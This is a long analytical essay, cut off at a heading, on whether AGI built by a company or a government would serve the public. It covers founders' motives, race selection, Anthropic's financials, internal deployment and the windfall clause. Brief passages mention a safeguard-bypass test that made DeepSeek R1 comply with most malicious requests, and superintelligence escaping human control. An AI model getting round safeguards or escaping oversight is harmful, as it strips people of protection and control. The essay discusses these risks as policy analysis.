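In 2015 OpenAI's future founders were worried about Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind a year earlier. In May Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In December they and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit. According to the announcement, the world would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

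The OpenAI founders' emails became public after Musk sued the company. In 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. The next year, the founders discussed adding a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman that the proposed terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He wrote that they had all wanted to stop DeepMind's Demis Hassabis from becoming a dictator, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become one. Sutskever also asked why Altman cared so much about being chief executive.

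The emails are good evidence that the founders sincerely feared one person controlling AGI, because they said so in private and even though it somewhat damaged their relationships. The emails are much weaker evidence of what any of the founders would do with AGI, because someone can sincerely fear a rival's control and still want control for himself.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI five years after it began and founded Anthropic in 2021. He has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains why a company worried about AI would build it. Refusing would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tried to start what he calls a "race to the top" by showing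 that a careful company could also succeed commercially, so that others would compete with it on safety.

More companies followed. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, named for its purpose. The founders' reasons differed in detail, but they all argued that powerful AI was coming, that the existing developers might handle it badly, and that someone more trustworthy should therefore build it too.

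Even if each founder is right about the others, starting another company could leave everyone worse off. A new company might reduce the incumbents' chance of coming first, but it also gives them another reason to hurry. Anthropic warns that close competition from China would push companies to release models sooner and with fewer precautions. The same reasoning applies to competition between American companies, including the pressure Anthropic puts on OpenAI.

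New entrants can also raise standards. Alberto recounts that when Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is how a race to the top should work, though a promise is easier to match than a costly delay. Entry may also do less harm in a crowded field, because a fifth competitor adds less pressure than a second. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic's entry has done more to raise standards or to add competitive pressure. Amodei now thinks that care within individual companies is not enough, and that developers must increase AI's capabilities more slowly.

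Deciding which developers count as careful is also difficult. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these companies and chose which figures to present, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

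These figures measure how well a developer prevents its customers from doing harm, not what the developer itself would do with AGI. A company could be excellent at refusing requests from terrorists while its owners used its best model to take power. Being careful includes preventing accidents, preventing misuse by customers and refusing to misuse the technology oneself, and a company could be good at any of these without being good at the others.

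### Companies or governments

Companies and governments differ most in the force they can command. A government already has an army, a police force and the legal authority to use them. Amodei, who finds it "somewhat awkward" to discuss AI companies as the head of one, ranks them below states as a danger because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Most of what a company would need to do to take over a country would be illegal or very suspicious. But companies can reach tens or hundreds of millions of users directly and could manipulate them through their products.

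A company can also acquire military force over time. Amodei cites Britain's East India Company, a trading firm that became something like a state and ruled much of India with its own army. So a company's present lack of soldiers is only partly reassuring, especially if AI could operate weapons.

Companies seem more accountable than governments, at least while they are weaker than the state. Directors, shareholders, customers and courts can all put pressure on a company, and a government can regulate it or shut it down. A government that built AGI would answer only to its own courts, legislature and voters, and in a dictatorship even those would offer little protection. If a company became strong enough to defy the government, however, it would answer only to its owners.

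Companies have the advantage in technical skill, since they employ the people who build the leading models, but governments have more experience protecting secrets from foreign spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means being able to stop the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. If another country steals a careful company's model, the care that went into building it may matter very little.

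A government takeover would not automatically solve this. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and executives at leading AI companies. It describes severe weaknesses in the security and management of advanced AI, including its supply chains, and argues that the United States has to fix them whether or not it launches a national project.

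Better security usually means more secrecy, which makes abuse easier to hide. A company has to reveal something about its products to sell them, and about its finances to raise money from the public. A classified government programme needs neither customers nor investors, and may be able to hide its existence from most of the legislature. But a company that keeps its best model for internal use could be almost as secretive.

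Amodei concludes that neither companies nor governments can be fully trusted with AI and that each should have checks on its power. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Altman said the two main risks of AI are that one person or company has too much power and that humans lose control of it. But a government and a company can check each other only while they have separate interests. If the government is the company's main customer and also directs its work, the company has less reason to refuse an improper request, and the government has less reason to regulate it strictly.

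### What kind of actor wins a race

Even if many developers are trustworthy, the first to build AGI might not be typical of the group. Suppose five developers are careful and five are hasty, and safety work slows the careful ones so that each hasty developer is twice as likely to finish first as each careful one. The chance that one of the hasty developers wins is then two-thirds, though only half the developers are hasty. As the reward for speed grows, the average developer's character becomes a worse guide to the winner's.

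Competition also discourages sharing before AGI exists, because rivals can copy whatever a developer publishes. A company that gave away its research might be the most willing to share AGI but the least likely to build it first. Secrecy during the race, however, does not prove that a developer would be selfish afterwards. In a 2016 email, Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Outsiders could not tell whether that was a sound plan or a convenient excuse until the company had AGI.

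Selection happens inside organisations as well. Someone who badly wants to control AGI will fight harder for the top job than someone who would be happy for others to have it. People who object to how a company behaves may leave, as Anthropic's founders did, leaving fewer people there to object. Those who start new companies also tend to be the most confident in their own judgement. If 20 people consider founding an AI company because they think they can be trusted with AGI, the few who go ahead probably include those who overrate themselves the most.

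Research on government careers suggests that whether a job attracts honest or dishonest people depends on what it offers. Hanna and Wang's *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017) reports that students in Bangalore who cheated in a dice game for money were more likely to want government jobs. Barfort and colleagues' *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019) reports the reverse in Denmark, where dishonest students were less likely to want them. A plausible explanation is that public office attracts dishonest people where it offers opportunities for corruption. Students choosing careers are very different from people founding AI companies, but if the same principle applies, the prospect of almost unlimited power could attract people who would abuse it.

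Being careful could also help a developer win the race, as Amodei hopes. Talented researchers may prefer to work for a company they consider responsible, and businesses may prefer to buy from one that doesn't leak their data or release unreliable products. But reliability attracts customers mainly because they benefit from it, and a developer gains no similar advantage from being willing to help people who cannot pay.

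### Character and position

Many claims about who can be trusted mix evidence about a person's character with evidence about their position. Character here means what someone would choose if they were free to, and position means what they stand to gain and who can stop them.

When Altman and Musk warned about Google in 2015, they had no AI company, and challengers benefit when people think the leader has too much power. Either public spirit or ambition could therefore explain their warning. Altman's more recent warning about one company holding too much power is somewhat better evidence of character, because he now runs a company it could apply to. But he gave up little by making it, and it could help him against rivals.

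*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that it would be unwise to let Amodei decide how fast the AI industry should go, even if his call to slow down development is sincere. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown could protect its position.

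An actor's position, meaning the limits on its power, is easier to observe than its character and stays the same when the leader changes. Outsiders can find out, for example, whether a company's chief executive could use AGI without anyone's permission. Character matters more as these limits disappear, but that is also when past conduct becomes a poor guide to future conduct. The argument for democracies is most convincing when it is about position, since elections and courts constrain good and bad leaders alike. The argument for careful companies usually depends on character, unless the company has given someone outside it the power to enforce that care.

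### If nobody can control it

All of this assumes that the first actor controls its AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself end up ruling the world. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark rejects Amodei's coalition strategy because he expects developers to build AGI before they know how to control it. If developers could control neither an American AGI nor a Chinese one, it would not matter which country's values they held.

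The possibility of losing control also changes how much risk is worth taking to put the better candidate first. In an example with invented numbers, the outcome is worth 90 if the better candidate comes first and keeps control of its AI, and 0 if whoever comes first loses control. At a steady pace, each of two candidates has a 50% chance of coming first, and whichever comes first has a 60% chance of keeping control. If the better candidate hurries, its chance of coming first rises to 70%, but the other hurries too, and the chance of keeping control falls to 50%.

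| Pace | Expected value if the worse candidate's victory is worth 50 | Expected value if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 42 | 30 |
| Hurried | 39 | 33 |

When the worse candidate's victory is worth 50, hurrying makes the expected outcome worse, even though it makes the better candidate more likely to win. Hurrying improves the expected outcome only when the other candidate would be terrible. This helps explain why people who favour racing emphasise the risk of permanent dictatorship, while their critics emphasise the risk of losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction might be considerably worse than a rival's dominance, which would strengthen the case against hurrying.

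The reply is that the chance of losing control depends on who builds the AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the probability of disaster is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer has a level of AI capability that it can handle safely and a level that it has actually reached. Safety research raises the safe level, and ordinary AI research raises the actual one. When tests show that the actual level is about to exceed the safe one, the developer avoids disaster only if it can stop advancing capabilities, so running the tests has almost no benefit if it ignores the results.

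Which actor develops AGI first could matter even to someone who cares only about avoiding a technical disaster. It would matter little if controlling AGI turned out to be impossible or very easy, because every developer would then get the same result. If control is possible but difficult, the outcome could depend on whether the developer is willing to stop. But that willingness depends partly on the size of its lead, since even a cautious developer may continue if a rival is two months behind.

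The developer best at keeping control of its AI may not be the one that would share the benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that catastrophic misuse by humans might become more likely if AI takeover turned out to be unrealistic. A dictatorship that tested its systems patiently and made sure they obeyed could avoid losing control of them, and would then have the loyal robot police that Aschenbrenner fears.

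## What a leading company gains from profit

A company needs a great deal of money to build AGI, and most investors expect a return. Even a developer whose leaders cared only about the public would have to make a profit, or convince investors that it eventually will. This pressure may be good for the public, since selling something cheaply to everyone is one of the best ways to spread its benefits. But that could stop being the most profitable strategy once a company has AI that can do most jobs on its own.

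### How one model pays for the next

Training a leading model takes capital, which investors provide because they expect revenue. The company earns that revenue by letting customers use the model. The revenue helps pay for the next model, and investors offer more capital if sales are growing.

Anthropic's finances became public on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives these results from it:

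| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | $693 million |

The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because the company's rising valuation made its convertible notes more valuable. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September.

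Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, just over half of its operating costs. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the prospectus to calculate that at most 27% of the company's spending on computing power went to serving paying customers. Serving them would then have cost at most $2.4 billion, or 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

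Selling an existing model is therefore very profitable, and the cost of developing the next one is the main limit on profits. A company could make more money this year by stopping research, but leading models typically lose first place within weeks, so its customers would soon have a reason to leave. Mowshowitz notes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and claims that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

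Anthropic has raised $141 billion and holds about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it has already promised much of that to suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* puts its fixed or minimum commitments for computing and infrastructure at $265.6 billion or more through June 2030. Kahawatungu counts $637 billion, and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts run longer or give only a maximum. Even the lowest total averages about $66 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion, so if sales stopped growing, it would have almost no revenue left for salaries.

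OpenAI's commitments were even larger relative to its sales. In November 2025 Altman wrote that the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. Gan cites estimates suggesting that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025.

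Investors are also paying for future profits. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), some of them valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October. For investors to earn 10% a year on that price, the company would eventually need about $150 billion in annual profit, more than twice its current annual revenue. Shareholders will not be able to outvote the founders, and NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Investors can still influence the company by refusing to buy its shares, because a lower share price would make the next model harder to pay for.

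### Selling access or keeping the model inside

Suppose a company develops a model that can do AI research, run a business and trade in financial markets. The company could sell access to the model or keep it for itself.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will keep more of their best systems for internal use. The main reason is that using these systems to speed up research might be worth far more to a company than selling access to them. Another reason is secrecy, since rivals that cannot buy a model cannot use it for their own research and may not realise how far behind they are.

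There is some evidence that companies already delay releasing models. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Voice Engine, its speech system, for more than a year. But as Stix and colleagues note, OpenAI used the early version of Voice Engine to work on safety, and a delayed release is weak evidence that a company would keep a model internal permanently. Safe Superintelligence is a better example, since it plans to sell nothing until it has a safe superintelligence. It can go without revenue for as long as its investors are patient.

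Computing power makes the choice harder because every chip that serves a customer could be doing research instead. In Gan's baseline scenario, a company puts 50% of its computing power into making AI more capable, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. AI then surpasses human scientists after 18 months, as in Gan's earlier scenario. The total amount of computing power doubles every six months, but doubling the amount used for research makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. If *x* is the percentage used for research, the number of months, *T*, is given by

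2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

Cutting research to 25% of computing power would stretch the 18 months to 22.1. Gan does not consider a company that turns all its customers away, but setting research's share to 95% in the formula gives 14.6 months. The company would give up more than a year of revenue to finish 3.4 months earlier. If doubling the computing power for research also doubled its speed, the gain would be 4.6 months.

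That would usually be a bad trade if progress were steady, but it might be a good one in an intelligence explosion, because 3.4 months is nearly as long as the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models today.

The company would also have to pay its bills in the meantime. If Anthropic's minimum commitments were spread evenly over the four years to June 2030, its cash would cover them for about two years, ignoring salaries and other expenses. It could probably go 15 months without customers, especially if investors who believed it was about to build AGI offered it more money. So a company might need customers for years and then stop needing them when it gets close to AGI.

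Suppliers could be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that these suppliers increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. A company that stopped selling AI and began competing with everyone else would depend on its competitors' data centres.

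A leading company could earn more by running businesses with its model than by renting the model out. Suppose lawyers charge $200 to draft a contract and the model can do it for $2. If no rival has a similar model, law firms might pay the company $100 per contract, leaving it $98 after the cost of running the model. If the company opens its own law firm, it could charge clients $190 and keep $188. But it would need licences, insurance and the clients' trust, and other law firms might stop buying its products. If a rival sold a similar model for $3 per contract, competition between law firms would push prices down and the company wouldn't earn much either way.

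Trading needs no customers and is easier to hide, but it is harder to expand, because a trader who buys large amounts of an underpriced share pushes its price up. Much of the profit would come from other traders' losses, so the public would gain little from it.

Regulation gives companies another reason to use a model internally rather than release it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), developers have few duties to disclose what they do internally, and most obligations begin when they release a system. However, the rules for internal use and release may differ less than this suggests. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed US and EU legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release.

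A company could sell an older model and use the income to run its best one internally. Its customers would still benefit, but later. This might be a reasonable compromise if progress were steady, but if progress were accelerating, a model a few months old could be several generations behind.

Safety research competes for the same chips, which is the main subject of Gan's paper. The baseline scenario assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI. Raising safety research's share of computing power from 5% to 14.8%, with the entire increase taken from customers, lowers that chance to 58%. Doing more of the research early lowers it to about 51%, with the same loss of services to customers.

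The extra computing power could also come from capability research. When research already gets a large share, taking a little away barely slows it down. Gan calculates that when research gets more than 64% of computing power, slowing it harms customers less than cutting their services. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, which suggests that it should slow research, though the figure includes spending on free users. But Anthropic has a commercial incentive not to slow research, because delaying its next model would help its rivals.

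### Why buyers usually get most of the value

If a company sells access to its AGI, its customers may gain much more than it does. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American innovators outside farming have kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations since the Second World War. Almost all the rest went to buyers through lower prices and better products.

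A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep its old price and profit from the savings, unless competitors force it to cut the price. If innovators kept most of the gains, profits would therefore rise a lot when productivity did. Nordhaus used data on productivity and profits to estimate that innovators at first keep about 7% of the value they create. He judged that this profit shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy them, while buyers keep benefiting.

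The two figures can be combined by discounting future gains, which means counting them for less the later they arrive. The innovator's overall share is its initial share multiplied by *d*/(*d* + *e*), where *d* is the discount rate and *e* is the rate at which its profit shrinks. With a discount rate of 9%, the overall share is 7% × 9/(9 + 20), or about 2.2%.

The strongest case for letting companies pursue profit is that even a company that cared only about money would leave 97.8% of the value it created to others. Giving half its profit to charity would raise that share only to 98.9%. If becoming more charitable made the company create even 2% less value, everyone else would be worse off.

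Nordhaus calculated that the roughly $6 trillion rise in the value of "new economy" firms between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the value they created. If a company keeps only the estimated 2.2%, it would have to create about $68 trillion of value to be worth $1.5 trillion. Investors in AI companies may expect them to create that much, or to keep a much larger share than earlier innovators did.

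### What could be different about AGI

The 2.2% is an average over decades of ordinary technologies. AGI might be different, for example because its developer could have more market power. The next table applies the same formula to a company that at first keeps a hypothetical 50% of the value.

| Share kept at first | How fast competitors erode the profit | Share kept overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% a year | 2.2% |
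| 50% | It halves every four months | 2.1% |
| 50% | 20% a year | 15.5% |
| 50% | Never | 50% |

A company could start with far more market power than the innovators Nordhaus studied and still keep only about 2% of the value if its rivals were four months behind. If its lead never ended, it would keep half. So profit serves the public best when the first developer has only a short lead, which is also when it matters least who comes first. Buyers also gain nothing from a model that the company refuses to sell.

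AGI could also replace labour. Suppose an accountant earns $50,000 and an AI system can do the same work for $5,000. If competition passes on all the savings, the accountant's clients gain $45,000. If she finds another job for $20,000, she loses $30,000, leaving a net gain of $15,000. Earlier technologies usually left people with other work that machines could not do, but AGI might do her next job more cheaply too. Clients would still gain, but someone who had lived mainly on her wages might not be able to buy much, however low prices were.

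Finally, Nordhaus's estimate doesn't count harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Shareholders can normally lose only what they invested. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused a disaster costing $10 trillion, other people would bear at least $8.5 trillion of it. The company therefore has too little financial reason to prevent such a disaster, even if it expects to pay as much of the cost as it can.

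### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AI can do people's jobs, companies and governments will lose their main reason to invest in people.

The name comes from the "resource curse": many countries rich in oil or minerals are governed worse than one would expect from their wealth. A government that lives off taxes on wages has a selfish reason to provide schools, hospitals and courts, because healthy and educated people earn more. It also has to listen to its citizens, because they could strike or leave. A government that lives off oil needs to control the oil fields and pay the soldiers who guard them.

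Drago and Laine think AGI could put every country in a similar position. Companies would replace their employees, starting with the most junior. Governments would then get most of their revenue from AI and its owners, and ordinary people would lose the bargaining power their work gives them. This could happen without anyone intending harm, if each company just tried to cut costs and each government tried to maintain its revenue.

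Norway remained free and well governed after finding oil because it already had strong democratic institutions. Drago and Laine take this as a reason to strengthen such institutions before AGI arrives. They also want AI tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and technical defences against AI catastrophes so that governments have less reason to centralise control of AI.

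Social scientists disagree about whether the resource curse exists. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that relying more on oil and minerals generally made them less democratic. Some countries may have been badly governed before they found oil. If so, the analogy with AI is weaker, but AI could still affect bargaining power in a way that oil did not because AI, unlike oil, could replace most workers.

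Another objection is that democracies already spend a lot on people who do not work. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on wages, but they vote, so politicians look after them. This objection is a good one unless AI lets governments ignore elections because they no longer need soldiers and officials who might disobey.

Critics can also point out that companies need customers. An oil exporter can sell to foreigners, but if people everywhere lost their incomes, few foreigners could afford to buy. That would hurt companies that sell to ordinary consumers more than those that sell data centres, weapons or scientific research to governments, other companies and the rich.

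The argument is more convincing about power than about poverty. The owners of AI could lose their reason to invest in people without gaining a reason to harm them, and AI could make it very cheap to give everyone a comfortable life. But people who lived on the owners' gifts would have little say if the owners changed their minds.

### Promising to give away extreme profits

One way to reduce this dependence is to have AI companies promise donations in advance, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). A company would bind itself to donate a significant part of any profits so large that it could not earn them without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to reducing harms from the AI that generated it. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way of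 sharing AI profits, because taxes might not be enough if a few companies made monopoly profits.

A company could give away a larger share of its profits as they rise, as with a progressive income tax. The following brackets are a hypothetical example for a company with a profit of $2 trillion in a world economy of $120 trillion a year.

| Part of annual profit | Share given away | Amount given away |
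|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The company would give away $170.8 billion, or 8.5% of its profit. Shared equally among about 8.2 billion people, this comes to $21 each. If it all went to the poorest billion instead, they would get $171 each, which would mean much more to them than $21 would to most people.

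Signing the clause costs a company very little at first. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of making $2 trillion in some future year, the expected cost for that year is about $1.7 billion, and the other 99% of the time it may pay nothing. In return, it could improve its relations with governments and the public, and might more easily hire people who want AI to benefit everyone. Sincere leaders could also use the clause to bind successors who might not be sincere.

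The company's incentive changes once it has the money, because getting out of the promise would save it $170.8 billion. It could also afford excellent lawyers. To avoid paying, it might move profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, or spend so much on new data centres that it reported little profit. It could also keep AGI for internal use and gain power instead of money. The clause applies to profit, so a company that never sold its best model might owe nothing. Signing could also put the company at a disadvantage if a rival that had not signed could offer investors more.

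No leading AI company appears to have signed a clause of this kind. The closest was OpenAI's cap on profits, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and reserved anything above that for its nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic plans instead to put 5% of its shares into an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would be worth $75 billion, and the fund would not have to wait for extreme profits to receive them. If the company paid out all its profit, the fund would receive more than the invented clause would give away at annual profits below about $1.5 trillion, and less at higher profits. But Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to get any money. If the company reinvested its profits,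 the shares could become more valuable, whereas a windfall clause would pay nothing.

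## What a government in the lead would want from AGI

A government can collect taxes whether or not anyone buys its AI, so it has less need than a company to sell AGI to the public. Its main problem is security, because no court or police force protects one country from another. Even a government with good intentions has to worry about what its rivals could do to it, so much of what it would want from AGI is power relative to them.

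### Weapons, wealth and standards

A government would probably use AGI first in cyberspace, because a cyberattack needs no new factories. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the US under secretary of war for research and engineering, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch weaknesses in software, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A government that has such a model before anyone else can repair its own systems and break into those of other countries.

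AGI could also plan operations, analyse intelligence and design weapons, but nuclear weapons limit how much this would achieve against a major power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND and Perry World House collection, James Fearon doubts that even superhuman AI could disarm a nuclear power. A first strike would be extremely complex, nobody could test it under real conditions, and the target could use decoys, vary its behaviour at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. He concludes that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, AGI would give its owner much more power over countries without nuclear weapons than over China, Russia or the United States.

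Fearon worries more that individuals and small groups could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons. That risk would give even a public-spirited government a reason to restrict access to AGI.

A richer country can also afford a stronger military. Suppose two countries have equal economies and each spends 3% of its income on defence. If AGI makes one of them ten times richer, the other would have to spend 30% of its income to match the leader's defence budget. The leader could stay ahead without raising taxes or neglecting its hospitals. It could also offer other countries loans, investment and access to its market in return for their support.

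Finally, a leading government could influence the technical standards that everyone else's AI has to meet. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would have a reason to join, because governments might pay more for systems that met the standards and lucrative markets might exclude systems that didn't. The cartel could make everyone safer, but it would also let its members decide what other countries can buy and who can sell it to them.

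### When defence looks like a threat

A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state then responds, and both may end up worse off.

Suppose country A uses an AI model to check the software that runs its power stations, and finds 1,000 weaknesses. It fixes all of them, which is purely defensive. But country B's power stations run the same software, so A now has a list of 1,000 ways to shut them down. A could share the list, but B would not know whether A had kept some of the weaknesses to itself. B's safest response is to build a similar model, which A then has to worry about.

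States have faced this problem with other weapons, but they could count each other's planes and missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Two countries could go to war because both expected to win. Inspections might help, but Vaynman and Volpe note that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would therefore need access to a country's military and commercial secrets.

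Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in their essays about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security, which he says is already happening in the commercial sector. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, but a government in the lead has good reasons to hide its progress. If it did, a faster race would make the dangerous period shorter but more confusing while it lasted.

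Mistaken beliefs can cause a war. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, so a leader who expects to lose his nuclear deterrent might attack first, even if Fearon is right that he would keep it. American statements could increase that fear. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Chinese military planners would be unwise to dismiss such statements.

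### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. These four years are probably the best historical evidence of what a government would do if it alone had AGI.

The United States did not start a preventive war while it alone had nuclear weapons, though some people wanted it to use that advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. President Truman made no such threat, and when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, he supplied the city by air.

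Moral restraint was only one possible reason Truman did not attack the Soviet Union while the United States alone had atomic bombs. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself bring surrender. The monopoly therefore did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, so Truman's restraint doesn't show what he would have done with one.

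The United States also did not share its weapons. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1944 that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. But in 1946 Congress, most of which knew nothing of this agreement, passed an Atomic Energy Act that ended cooperation with all other countries, including Britain. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

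The American government did offer to give the bomb up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mines onward, and would help all countries to use it peacefully. The Baruch Plan had three main conditions:

- Inspectors would have access to every country, including the Soviet Union.
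- No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.
- The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

Days later the Soviet Union proposed to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out controls afterwards, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its weapons work while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never carried out.

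Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied these negotiations in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) for lessons about technologies such as AI. They found that radical proposals for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be weak and cynical. An American official could back the Baruch Plan to prevent an arms race, or because he expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe American policy as closer to muddling through than to a grand strategy, so the United States may not have had one consistent aim.

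The plan might have failed on any terms. Stalin had ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained American designs. Still, the episode suggests that a leading state might offer to share AGI by promising real benefits to everyone, on terms that protected its lead until it trusted its rivals. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would also attach conditions to the benefits.

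The United States also overestimated its lead. In July 1948 its intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, almost four years later than it actually did. A government with AGI could make the same mistake if a rival kept its best model secret.

AGI differs from the bomb in ways that make the comparison less reassuring. It could remove some of the limits that Truman faced because, unlike a bomb, it could design weapons and run the factories that make them. Using it would also be less horrifying, so a president who would never destroy a city might be willing to switch off its electricity until its government gave in.

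Other differences make sharing more likely. Atomic energy had few civilian uses in the 1940s, and Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme began only in 1953, after the monopoly had ended. AGI would be useful to hospitals and businesses immediately, so there would be more to gain from sharing it and more pressure to do so. But sharing only the peaceful part would be harder, since a system that can design a medicine might also be able to design a poison.

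### How a government could take control of a company's AGI

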